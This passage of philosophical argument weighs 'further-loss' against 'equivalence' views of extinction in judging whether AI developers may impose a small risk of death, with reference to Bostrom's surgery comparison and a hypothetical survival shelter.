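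The argument against AI developers therefore doesn't require a further-loss view. Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still complain about her own 1 percent risk of death. Further-loss views matter more for answering Bostrom, because his comparison with surgery leaves out the future. A patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from existing, as extinction would. If 100 trillion future people count as much as those alive now, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a trillion lives in expectation, far more than even a very long delay would lose. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, when future people count, a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

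The two kinds of view also differ about how much a company could do to make up for the risk it imposes. Suppose it built a shelter in which 10,000 people could survive a disaster that killed everyone else, and later repopulate the world. On a further-loss view, the shelter would remove much of what is bad about the disaster. On an equivalence view, it would make almost no difference, because nearly eight billion people would still die, and a person without a place in the shelter would have the same complaint against the company as before.
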